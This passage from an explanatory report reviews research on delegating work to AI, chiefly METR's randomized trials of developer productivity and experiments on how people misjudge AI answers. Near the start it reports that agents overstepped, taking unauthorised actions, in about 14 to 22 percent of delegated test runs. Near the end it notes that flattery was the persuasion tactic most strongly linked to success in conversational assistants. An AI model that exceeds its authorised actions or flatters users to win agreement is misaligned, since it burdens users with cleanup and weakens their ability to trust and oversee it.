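Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents were already known to overstep, and agents may do so less often on everyday requests. On the other hand, the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance, so they missed any other ways the agents overstepped. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so the results don't show how often agents overstep during hours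 of unsupervised work.

Like a success score, the simple delegation threshold ignores side effects in successful tasks, because it counts cleanup only when the task fails. If the accountant also has to spend 45 minutes undoing an unauthorised entry in 19 percent of the accounts that the agent gets right, her threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.62, assuming she notices every such entry.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the framework and the type of task, though the study cannot show that asking caused it. If it did, and each overstep takes 45 minutes to undo, asking saves an average of about three minutes per completed task. A question that takes the accountant longer than that to answer would take more of her time than it saves, unless it prevents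 an act she could not undo in 45 minutes.

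## The randomized trial of experienced developers and its follow-up

Benchmark scores and an agent's own reports leave out the time a user spends on a delegated task, and the user can misjudge that time too. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that measured how long developers took to finish whole tasks with and without AI, and asked them what difference they thought it made. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI lengthened the work, although the developers believed it had shortened it. The trial did not measure how often the AI tools succeeded or the value of the finished work.

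### How the trial worked

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and set demanding standards for new work. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer first listed work the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, split into tasks of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

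METR defined the tasks before randomizing because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. But AI can raise the line count by writing wordier code, and developers can raise the number of changes by splitting one into two.

When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They usually ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were at the frontier when the trial began. METR supplied Cursor subscriptions and a short training session. When METR forbade AI, developers could still use search engines but not generative AI tools.

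Developers submitted each finished piece of code for review, made the changes the reviewer requested, and recorded the time they spent before and after the review. The recorded time normally included all the work needed to meet the project's standards, which are harder to satisfy than a benchmark's automated tests.

The developers timed themselves, so they might have kept time differently when using AI. METR checked this against screen recordings. On the tasks it could compare, AI increased the length of the recordings by 25 percent and the times that the developers reported by 24 percent. Reviewers had also not looked at 27 of the tasks by the end of the study, so METR had to fill in an average review time for them. If these tasks had needed a full hour of review in one group and none in the other, the slowdown would still have been 14 or 23 percent, depending on which group got the hour.

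Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, but they were paid this way both with and without AI. METR considered a bonus for each finished task and decided that it might tempt people to split tasks or lower their standards.

### How METR calculated the effect

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

An S of −0.5 means tasks take half as long when developers are allowed to use AI, and an S of 1 means they take twice as long. S measures the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it, because developers with permission could still do a task by hand.

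A coin flip can give one group harder tasks, and here it seems to have done so. Developers had forecast that the tasks in the AI group would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and those in the other group 106. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

to all 246 tasks. T is the time a task took, A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever these do not explain. β is then the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. Since the equation is in logarithms, S = exp(β) − 1, and the published slowdown of 19 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecasts cannot favour either group, because the developers made them before anyone knew which tasks would get AI.

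Without the correction, the tasks with AI took 34 percent longer. The forecasts account for most of the drop from 34 to 19 percent, since 1.34 divided by 116/106 is 1.22. Other versions of the regression gave results similar to the published one.

### What the developers expected and what happened

METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the study and offered to pay them more the closer their predictions were, up to $50 for most of them and $100 for about a third.

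| Whose estimate | When | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Without seeing the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Without seeing the result | −38% |
| The 16 developers | Before the coin flip for each task | −24% |
| The 16 developers | After the trial | −20% |
| Measured | | +19% (95 percent interval +2% to +39%) |

On these figures, a task that takes an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with AI allowed. The developers had expected it to take 46 minutes, and afterwards thought it had taken 48. The experts, who were less close to the work, gave less accurate estimates.

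The trial had only sixteen developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2 percent, so it barely excludes no effect. The evidence for the perception gap is stronger. Even if AI had added only 2 percent to the time their work took, developers who thought it had saved them 20 percent would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The 20 percent figure has its own weakness, since it comes from one question in the exit survey. The question asked each developer how much AI had changed the time their tasks took, with 2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow and 1 for no change. One number had to cover an average of fifteen tasks, and METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some answers may have relied on old memories. Developers may also have more or less repeated their earlier forecasts. The 24 percent figure avoids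 these problems because it is based on a pair of forecasts for every task. It is therefore safer to conclude that the developers expected AI to help, and that weeks of using it did little to change their minds, than to rely much on the exact size of the later estimate.

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. These correlations don't show that the developers knew where AI would help, since a long task tends to be long with or without it.

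Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had expected to save a third or more of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The developers were therefore badly calibrated, because they were too optimistic overall, but they had some discrimination, because their forecasts ranked the three groups in the right order.

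Developers could in principle have corrected their forecasts by subtracting 43 points from each, the gap between the 24 percent saving they expected on average and the measured 19 percent slowdown. They would then have expected AI to save time only on tasks where they had forecast a saving of more than 43 percent, and would have done the rest by hand. Even on the tasks with the highest forecast savings, AI made little difference to completion time, so most of the benefit would have come from the tasks on which they stopped using it. But each of the three groups holds only about 80 tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of the data.

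### Why they kept using tools that slowed them down

In METR's trial, developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. A developer who could tell when the tools were slowing them down, and who cared only about time, would have stopped using them, so allowing AI would have added almost no time. Yet in the recordings METR analysed, developers prompted an AI model in about 84 percent of these tasks. They believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Using it added 11 minutes to a task that would otherwise have taken an hour, less than the error of more than 20 minutes in their estimate of the time.

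The developers knew that they were in a study of AI, and several said that they sometimes overused it as a result. Those who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who said they used it normally, though Becker and colleagues do not consider the difference clear.

The developers also delegated only modestly. They used Cursor's agent on 55 percent of the tasks with AI allowed and its chat on 48 percent, so the trial mixes delegation with requests for advice. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, all reported having to modify it, and 56 percent said they often made major changes. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The trial is evidence about short, supervised delegation, and an agent that works alone for hours could produce a different kind of error.

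Overlooked failures therefore probably did not cause the developers' wrong belief about time. The developers could have had a fairly accurate idea of the AI's success rate and still misjudged how long prompting, reading and repairing took, or how quickly they would have done the job by hand.

The recordings show where some of the time went. METR's labellers watched 143 hours of video and marked what the developer was doing about every ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They also had to write prompts, and they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. For a one-hour task that took 71 minutes with AI, that is about six minutes of reviewing and three of waiting, and none of these activities takes long enough to stand out while it is happening.

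### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, unclear or mixed evidence for ten, and evidence against six. Four of the five help explain why the AI was of little use to these particular developers.

One factor is how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them more on the types of task they had rated beforehand as familiar, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. They praised it for unfamiliar tasks. One developer had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change, and estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

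The size and complexity of the projects also made the tools less useful. One developer found that during a large rewrite the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed and made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which he had to find and remove. Much of what experienced contributors know about such projects is also unwritten. Developers complained that the AI edited the wrong place, or removed a line that looked useless but protected users of an older version.

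Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial and has written about it, worked on jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests. Although neighbouring folders contained plenty of examples, the agent left out the link to the bug that each test concerned, and it made up new things to test instead of reproducing what users had reported. He had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompt. He notes that none of this would matter much on a throwaway project.

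The fourth explanation, low reliability, covers the rejected suggestions. One developer tried for at least an hour to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all of the AI's code and wrote his own. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on some of these projects, but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules.

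The remaining explanation, over-optimism, differs from the others because it concerns why the developers kept using AI, whatever the tools were like. The evidence for it is mainly the gap between what developers believed and what was measured, so it partly restates what it is meant to explain. It also explains the average slowdown better than the variation across tasks. If optimism about a particular task had slowed developers on that task, the slowdown should have been largest where they expected the most help, but it was smallest there.

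These explanations limit how far the result generalizes. Becker and colleagues say that the trial does not show that AI slows down most developers, and that AI could well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial also does not rule out that later models would help the same developers on the same projects, since most of the tasks date from February and March 2025.

The 44 percent of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25 percent faster with AI, which at first suggested that long practice might help. Then a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. AI had slowed him, and adding him brought the group's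 estimate to about zero. Denicola doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown, because he thinks Cursor's agent is easy enough to learn that METR's training was sufficient.

### Speed and ease

Developers may have had a good reason to use AI even when it slowed them down. Some found that it made tasks less tiring, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial, when METR was no longer paying them. Becker and colleagues take this continued use as a sign that developers got something of value from Cursor, and doubt that they kept using it only because they misjudged its effect on their speed. But they class the trade of speed for ease as an unclear factor, because other developers noticed no difference in effort.

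If the developers kept using the tool because it made work easier, that was not a mistake, but their belief that it saved time was still wrong, and time was what METR had asked about. Ease may have contributed to the error if people judge how long a task took partly by how hard it felt. The trial did not test this, but Denicola's account fits it. He made a game of getting the agent to write repetitive tests with as little help from him as possible. He found this more fun than writing them himself, though he does not think it was faster. When he reread the reports he had written after each task, he saw how much time he had spent on false starts and was no longer surprised by the slowdown.

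He also had better evidence than most users, but it was still inconclusive. One of his tasks with AI took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the estimated 30 minutes, and another took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. He points out that these tasks might have taken even longer by hand, and that he had also both overestimated and underestimated the time for tasks without AI.

A developer does each task only once, so nobody sees how long it would have taken with the opposite choice about using AI. Randomly assigning tasks solves this problem for a group, but it would be of little use to one person. Suppose a developer ran METR's experiment alone on about fifteen tasks, a sixteenth of the total, and his times varied as much as those in the trial. His uncertainty, on the regression's logarithmic scale, would be four times as large, so tools that made no difference could appear to save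 him 46 percent of his time or add 86 percent to it. He would need nearly 200 tasks, or about 400 hours of work, to tell a 19 percent slowdown from no effect, and by then he would probably be using a newer model. The developers could therefore have missed the slowdown even if they were paying attention.

### More work or the same work

Tasks could also have taken longer with AI because developers did more. The task descriptions left some freedom, and developers with an agent might add a feature or a test they would otherwise skip. They wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour of work on tasks with AI, although that difference could be due to chance or wordier code. However, developers who said their tasks had grown with AI slowed down less than those who said they had not. The finished code seemed to be of similar quality with and without AI, and time spent after review averaged 15 minutes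 with AI and 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra time probably did not add much value, but the trial was not designed to measure value, and developers' reports of how much their tasks grew are as open to error as their reports of speed.

### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial and explain why they don't trust its results. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and younger ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. The developers again chose the tasks and METR again randomly decided which ones they could use AI on, but it paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

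| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The +19 percent estimate also comes from sixteen developers and the −18 percent estimate from only ten of them, working on different tasks, so the change between the two does not cleanly measure how much the tools had improved.

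METR reports a speed-up of −18% for the returning developers, where the minus sign means less time. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that presented this as new research showing an 18 percent productivity boost. These posts omit the interval, the larger group of new developers and METR's verdict that the data are unreliable. They also convert the figure incorrectly, since someone who takes 18 percent less time per task gets 22 percent more done in an hour. But Bowley also overstates when he writes that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. METR thinks this problem affects a minority of developers and tasks.

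A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the most enthusiastic users tended to stay out of the follow-up trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined told METR they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that he thought would take AI two hours and him twenty. METR concludes that the trial is missing both the people and the tasks with the most to gain, and that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. The cut in pay probably made this selection worse.

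The argument for a lower bound relies on the developers' own expectations, which the first trial had shown to be wrong on average. It holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, even when they misjudge how much it helps. Both trials offer some support for this. In the first, the slowdown was smallest on the tasks where developers expected the most from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, found a similar pattern in the data METR released from the second. It estimates that AI cut the time by 6 percent across the whole sample, and by 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast a much shorter time with AI. So it is reasonable to believe that the missing tasks would have raised the estimated speedup.

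It is unclear how much the withheld tasks would have raised the estimated saving, because nobody measured the saving on them. In a hypothetical case where developers withheld a quarter of their tasks, all tasks were equally long, and AI saved 4 percent of the time on the submitted ones, the overall saving would be 15.5 percent if AI halved the time on the withheld tasks and 8 percent if it saved only 20 percent on them. The developers who expected to work ten times as fast with AI are in no better position to estimate the saving on the withheld tasks than those who thought in 2025 that AI was saving them a fifth of their time. TFD tries a rougher version of this calculation, assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and resemble the most favourable part of the data, and estimates a saving of about 20 percent. It acknowledges that the result depends heavily on that assumption.

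METR lists further problems, which it considers less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the hard ones, the remaining tasks in that group were too easy, which made AI look slower than it was. Others said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, or that having an agent changed the sort of task they took on. If developers are doing different work, the time they save is not a simple measure of the value they gain.

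Timing tasks had also become difficult. A developer who starts an agent on one task, works on something unrelated for half an hour and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's result could fairly report either ten minutes or forty. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. This problem rarely arose in the first trial, where developers mostly used the tools on one task at a time. Denicola, who worked that way, thinks the bigger gains lie in running several agents in parallel and reviewing each in turn, and a trial that times tasks one by one is badly suited to detecting them.

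### What is left of the perception gap

The second trial does not show that the gap between perceived and actual speed-up has closed. METR's account gives no average for the developers' forecasts or their later estimates, so neither can be compared with the first trial's −24 and −20 percent. METR does report that some developers describe very high speed-ups, and it repeats its warning that such reports can be quite unreliable.

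The gap between developers' perceived and actual speedup can close even if they learn nothing about how much AI helps them. If the returning developers still thought in late 2025 that AI saved them 20 percent, and the estimate of 18 percent is about right, their belief had become nearly correct because the tools had improved. Developers who gave up AI because of the first trial would now be underestimating it, and working by hand would not reveal their mistake. METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, mainly because of its conversations with participants. It describes its own data as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

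The refusals are also evidence about how developers decide to delegate. Many of these developers were confident enough in their views of AI to turn down paid work, or to keep certain tasks out of the randomization, without any measurement of how AI affected them. Some may be right about their own work, but by opting out they prevented the comparison that would show it.

### Trials that nobody has to do by hand

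METR is looking for study designs that avoid this problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could persuade people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but it would drive away even more AI enthusiasts and make effects harder to detect. METR also planned to use questionnaires despite their biases, and its *Featured Research* includes a survey of 349 technical workers on the value they think AI adds to their work.

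Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, that did this with no condition without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

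Nobody in this design has a reason to refuse a task or hold one back, because everyone gets an AI model and METR chooses the work. But the design only compares one model with another. The results can help a developer decide whether to switch to the newer model, at least for tasks like this one, where the program's running time shows how well the work is going. They are less helpful for deciding whether to delegate at all, because the pilot gives no figure for how long the job takes by hand.

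## Experiments on how people judge AI answers and the effort AI saves

The developers in METR's trial never saw how long a task would have taken with the opposite choice about AI. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem with tasks that take a minute or two, which one group does with a chat assistant and another does alone. They can also set questions with known answers and compare how often the AI is right with how often people think it is.

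These experiments test what people believe about AI answers, and few also measure what people delegate. Typically, a participant reads a chat assistant's answer and decides whether to accept it, which is consultation rather than delegation. Some of the results should still apply to agents, because users of both have to write instructions, read the output, and guess from a few past results how the system will do next. But a wrong quiz answer leaves participants with nothing to clean up and no lost hours of work. The researchers also often chose the questions or scripted the assistant, so the accuracy rates in these experiments don't show how reliable agents are.

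### Expected and actual savings on small tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes without help. Each type of task had an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and adding two numbers or seven. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a chat window on the task page.

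In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could choose whether to use the assistant. They used it on 47 percent of tasks. A separate group, asked whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, chose AI for 33 percent. The gap was wider on the easy versions, where participants used the assistant on 38 percent of tasks and the separate group chose AI for 20 percent. More than a fifth of participants used AI to work out what day it will be two days after Monday, although almost nobody in the separate group said they would.

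Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups were different people and the question asked for a preference, not a forecast. Yu and colleagues also counted a single prompt as use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer. A safer conclusion is that when an assistant is already on the screen, people use it more often than their stated preferences suggest.

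The second study measured time and effort. In it, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them and how much effort they would need, and 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Effort was the average of five ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
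| Seconds saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save more than half of their time, but the measured saving was so small that it could have been due to chance. People with AI were ten seconds slower on the easy versions.

Nearly all of the error was in the predicted time with AI. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt, longer than the forecasters expected the whole task to take, and another 37.6 seconds on the response. Even those who pasted the instructions straight into the chat window needed 66 seconds.

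People can more easily predict how long a task takes without AI, because most have added up numbers and written thank-you notes all their lives. Yu and colleagues suggest that people lack such vivid memories of working with AI and so underestimate how long it takes. People may also picture only the few seconds in which the AI produces its answer and leave out the time they spend themselves, though the study did not test this.

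As a comparison, Yu and colleagues asked some forecasters about getting help from another, highly intelligent participant. These forecasters expected to save only 11 seconds, so Yu and colleagues argue that the illusion is specific to AI. But a human helper needs time to do the task, so even forecasters who ignored the work of handing it over would have expected to save little time. The comparison therefore can't show whether people remember that work when the helper is human.

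In the formula for the delegation threshold, these participants misjudged c, the time spent prompting and checking, but were nearly right about H, the time by hand. The assistant's failures hardly matter here, because Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers, only 2 percent of those given with AI, before comparing times. Without cleanup, the threshold is c/H. Based on the forecasts, it was 0.44, so an assistant that succeeded half the time would have seemed worth using. Based on the measured times, it was 0.92, and on the easy versions c was larger than H, so even a perfect assistant would have wasted time.

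The averages combine tasks with very different results. AI saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on editing a paragraph, but added 31 seconds to naming one Olympic medallist. It made six tasks faster and five slower, with no clear difference on the rest. Participants in the first study had some sense of these differences, since they used AI more on the harder versions (57 percent) than on the easy ones (38 percent).

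AI did reduce effort in the second study, though by less than people expected, because they overestimated how hard working alone would be. Some people may therefore have been willing to spend a few more seconds to make the task easier, as some of METR's developers were. But when Yu and colleagues asked participants in the third study to explain their choices, both those who used AI and those who didn't said their way was faster.

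The third study tested whether experience corrects the error. Of its 592 participants, some had to do two tasks with AI, some had to do two tasks by hand, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 percent of the time, against 27.7 percent for those who had started by hand. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster without AI. Starting by hand made no difference compared with the questionnaire, so the change in behaviour came from the two tasks with AI.

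Yu and colleagues warn of a loop in which using AI leads people to use it more and to estimate its benefits less accurately. Their study covers a few minutes in one session, and they acknowledge that participants may simply have continued what they were already doing. The timer was also hidden, so participants used AI without learning how long it took.

The size of the illusion probably doesn't apply to agents. Spending 49 seconds on prompting would be trivial for a five-hour task, but users could still overlook the longer instructions and extra checking such a task needs.

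### From one answer to the next

People use the answers they have seen from an AI assistant to predict how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this the human generalization function and measured it in a survey. Respondents estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of these before-and-after estimates, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

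For most randomly chosen pairs, respondents did not change their estimate, but the changes were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses, and it ranked a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that did not 81 percent of the time. The model predicted a 46 percent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

These inferences would often be sensible about a person. Someone who can work out how much of each extra dollar a household spends can usually do basic arithmetic. But Meta's Llama-2 answered a question of that kind correctly and then got a sum wrong. It also solved one puzzle about the positions of players on a football team but failed another with almost the same wording. In both pairs, seeing the correct answer had made respondents more confident that the model would get the other question right.

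A more capable model can therefore be worse for its users. Suppose two models can both do arithmetic, and one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees that model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all his math problems, including the single-variable ones it can't do. He would make fewer mistakes with the weaker model, because he would use it only for arithmetic.

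To find out whether this happens, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their successes matched people's expectations. The score for a question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the predicted belief that it will, and α is the weight on mistakes. They divide the average by the highest score the model could have had. A given α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when his belief is above α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. At 50 percent, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99 percent it had the worst, 0.379.

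Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious. But the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 at 99 percent, so GPT-4 was barely worse. With so much weight on mistakes, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. So people would have given any of the eight models roughly a 60 percent chance of correctly answering questions that it went on to fail. People's poor ability to tell which questions a model would fail is a stronger result than the ranking. The models are long out of date, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as people learned more about AI.

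Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that many of these inferences come from expecting AI to struggle with whatever people find difficult. They tested this on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82 percent of them, and the average person solved 67 percent. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. Participants, who had a financial incentive to predict accurately, lowered their forecast of success by 6.5 points for another person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT when the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points. They had partly realized that the AI was different, but they should not have lowered their forecasts for it at all.

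Participants also lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's ability more when it failed a problem that is easy for humans than when it failed a hard one, and raised it more when it solved a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who reasons this way ends up using AI for everything or for nothing. If AI beats people on one kind of task, that person concludes that it is more able in general, and so better at the other kind too.

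Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction with easy problems, of which people solved 78 percent and AI 66 percent, and hard ones, of which people solved 23 percent and AI again 66 percent. Each of 117 participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose one or the other for ten more problems of each kind. The best strategy was to choose a person for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average, compared with 13.2 for always using AI and 10.1 for always using people. Always using AI was therefore a smaller mistake than always using people, though Dreyfuss and Raux had picked success rates that made this likely.

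Dreyfuss and Raux found that 34 percent of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15 percent when it was presented as a neutral black box. The share who made the best choice rose from 55 percent with the human-like version to 73 percent with the black box. They argue that human-like presentation encourages people to judge AI as they would judge a person.

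The same habit can lead people to reject a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions, gives mostly useful answers but sometimes misunderstands the question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes it had made. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, like recommending baby food in answer to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

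The stranger mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of people who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Few people in either group went on to use it, about 6 compared with 15. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since participants saw only failures, but the amount depended on how humanlike the mistake seemed, which did not affect how useful the answer was.

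How much people rely on an AI tool depends on the number of errors it makes as well as their kind. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that had an error rate of 10, 30 or 50 percent, and people relied on it less the more errors they saw.

### Speed, length and confident wording

When users have no record of past answers, or can't tell which were right, they have to judge an answer by how it looks. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied this in seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched a person or a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Both were simulations with the same accuracy and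 speed.

Participants judged faster decisions to be more confident. People do tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a machine's response time may depend only on its hardware. Yet speed affected ratings of the robot more than ratings of the person. The robot also seemed more confident overall, with an average rating of 54 against 46 for identical behaviour. This gap was nearly as large as the one between correct decisions, which averaged 55, and wrong ones, which averaged 45.

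In another version, the person or the algorithm chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Ratings again depended on the speed of the answer and the difficulty of the question, but no longer on whether the answer was correct. People who ask an AI assistant a question can presumably often see how quickly it answers but not whether the answer is true.

An algorithm's past accuracy also affects how confident its new decisions seem. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one 79 percent accurate and the other 54 percent. Both were then 65 percent accurate, but the one that had done better before still seemed more confident. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, participants did not rate the algorithm as more confident than a person. Colombatto and Fleming infer that the illusion comes from people's beliefs about what machines are good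 at.

Their ratings measure how sure an agent seems, and an observer can think an agent is sure and wrong. But participants also trusted the robot more than the person, and in a separate experiment they were more willing to change their answer on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

Chat assistants also explain their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read questions with a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The three models were right on 50 to 63 percent of the questions, because Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the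 answers were no more accurate.

A language model's explanation can sound certain when the model isn't. Steyvers and colleagues could detect this because a model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities, which users never saw, were a reasonable guide to accuracy. They had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence, each in three lengths, and found that people's confidence changed with the wording. When the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates of whether answers were correct became better calibrated. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the hedged explanations led them to lower their estimates on questions the model was more likely to get wrong.

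This remedy depends on the model being able to judge its own accuracy reasonably well. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their successes from their failures, and an agent like that would hedge in the wrong places. Confident wording can also raise people's confidence whether or not it is justified. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with AI advice and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. They were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, and about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both effects are small, but the AI's certainty affected people's confidence more than its correctness did.

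Fluent conversation has a larger effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that discussed a question with the participant and one that only stated an answer. The conversation was substantially more persuasive. Better reasons in the conversation don't seem to explain the difference, since assistants were more persuasive for true answers than for false ones only when participants had been very confident to begin with. Of the persuaders' tactics, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

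### When the assistant is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong advice. Participants followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent. At those rates, if half of the advice were wrong, 46 percent of the advice people followed would be wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that people who consulted the assistant when it erred also became more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

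Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people still admit they don't know something when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Some newer models often answered most of them correctly. The results therefore concern how people respond to wrong answers and don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use.

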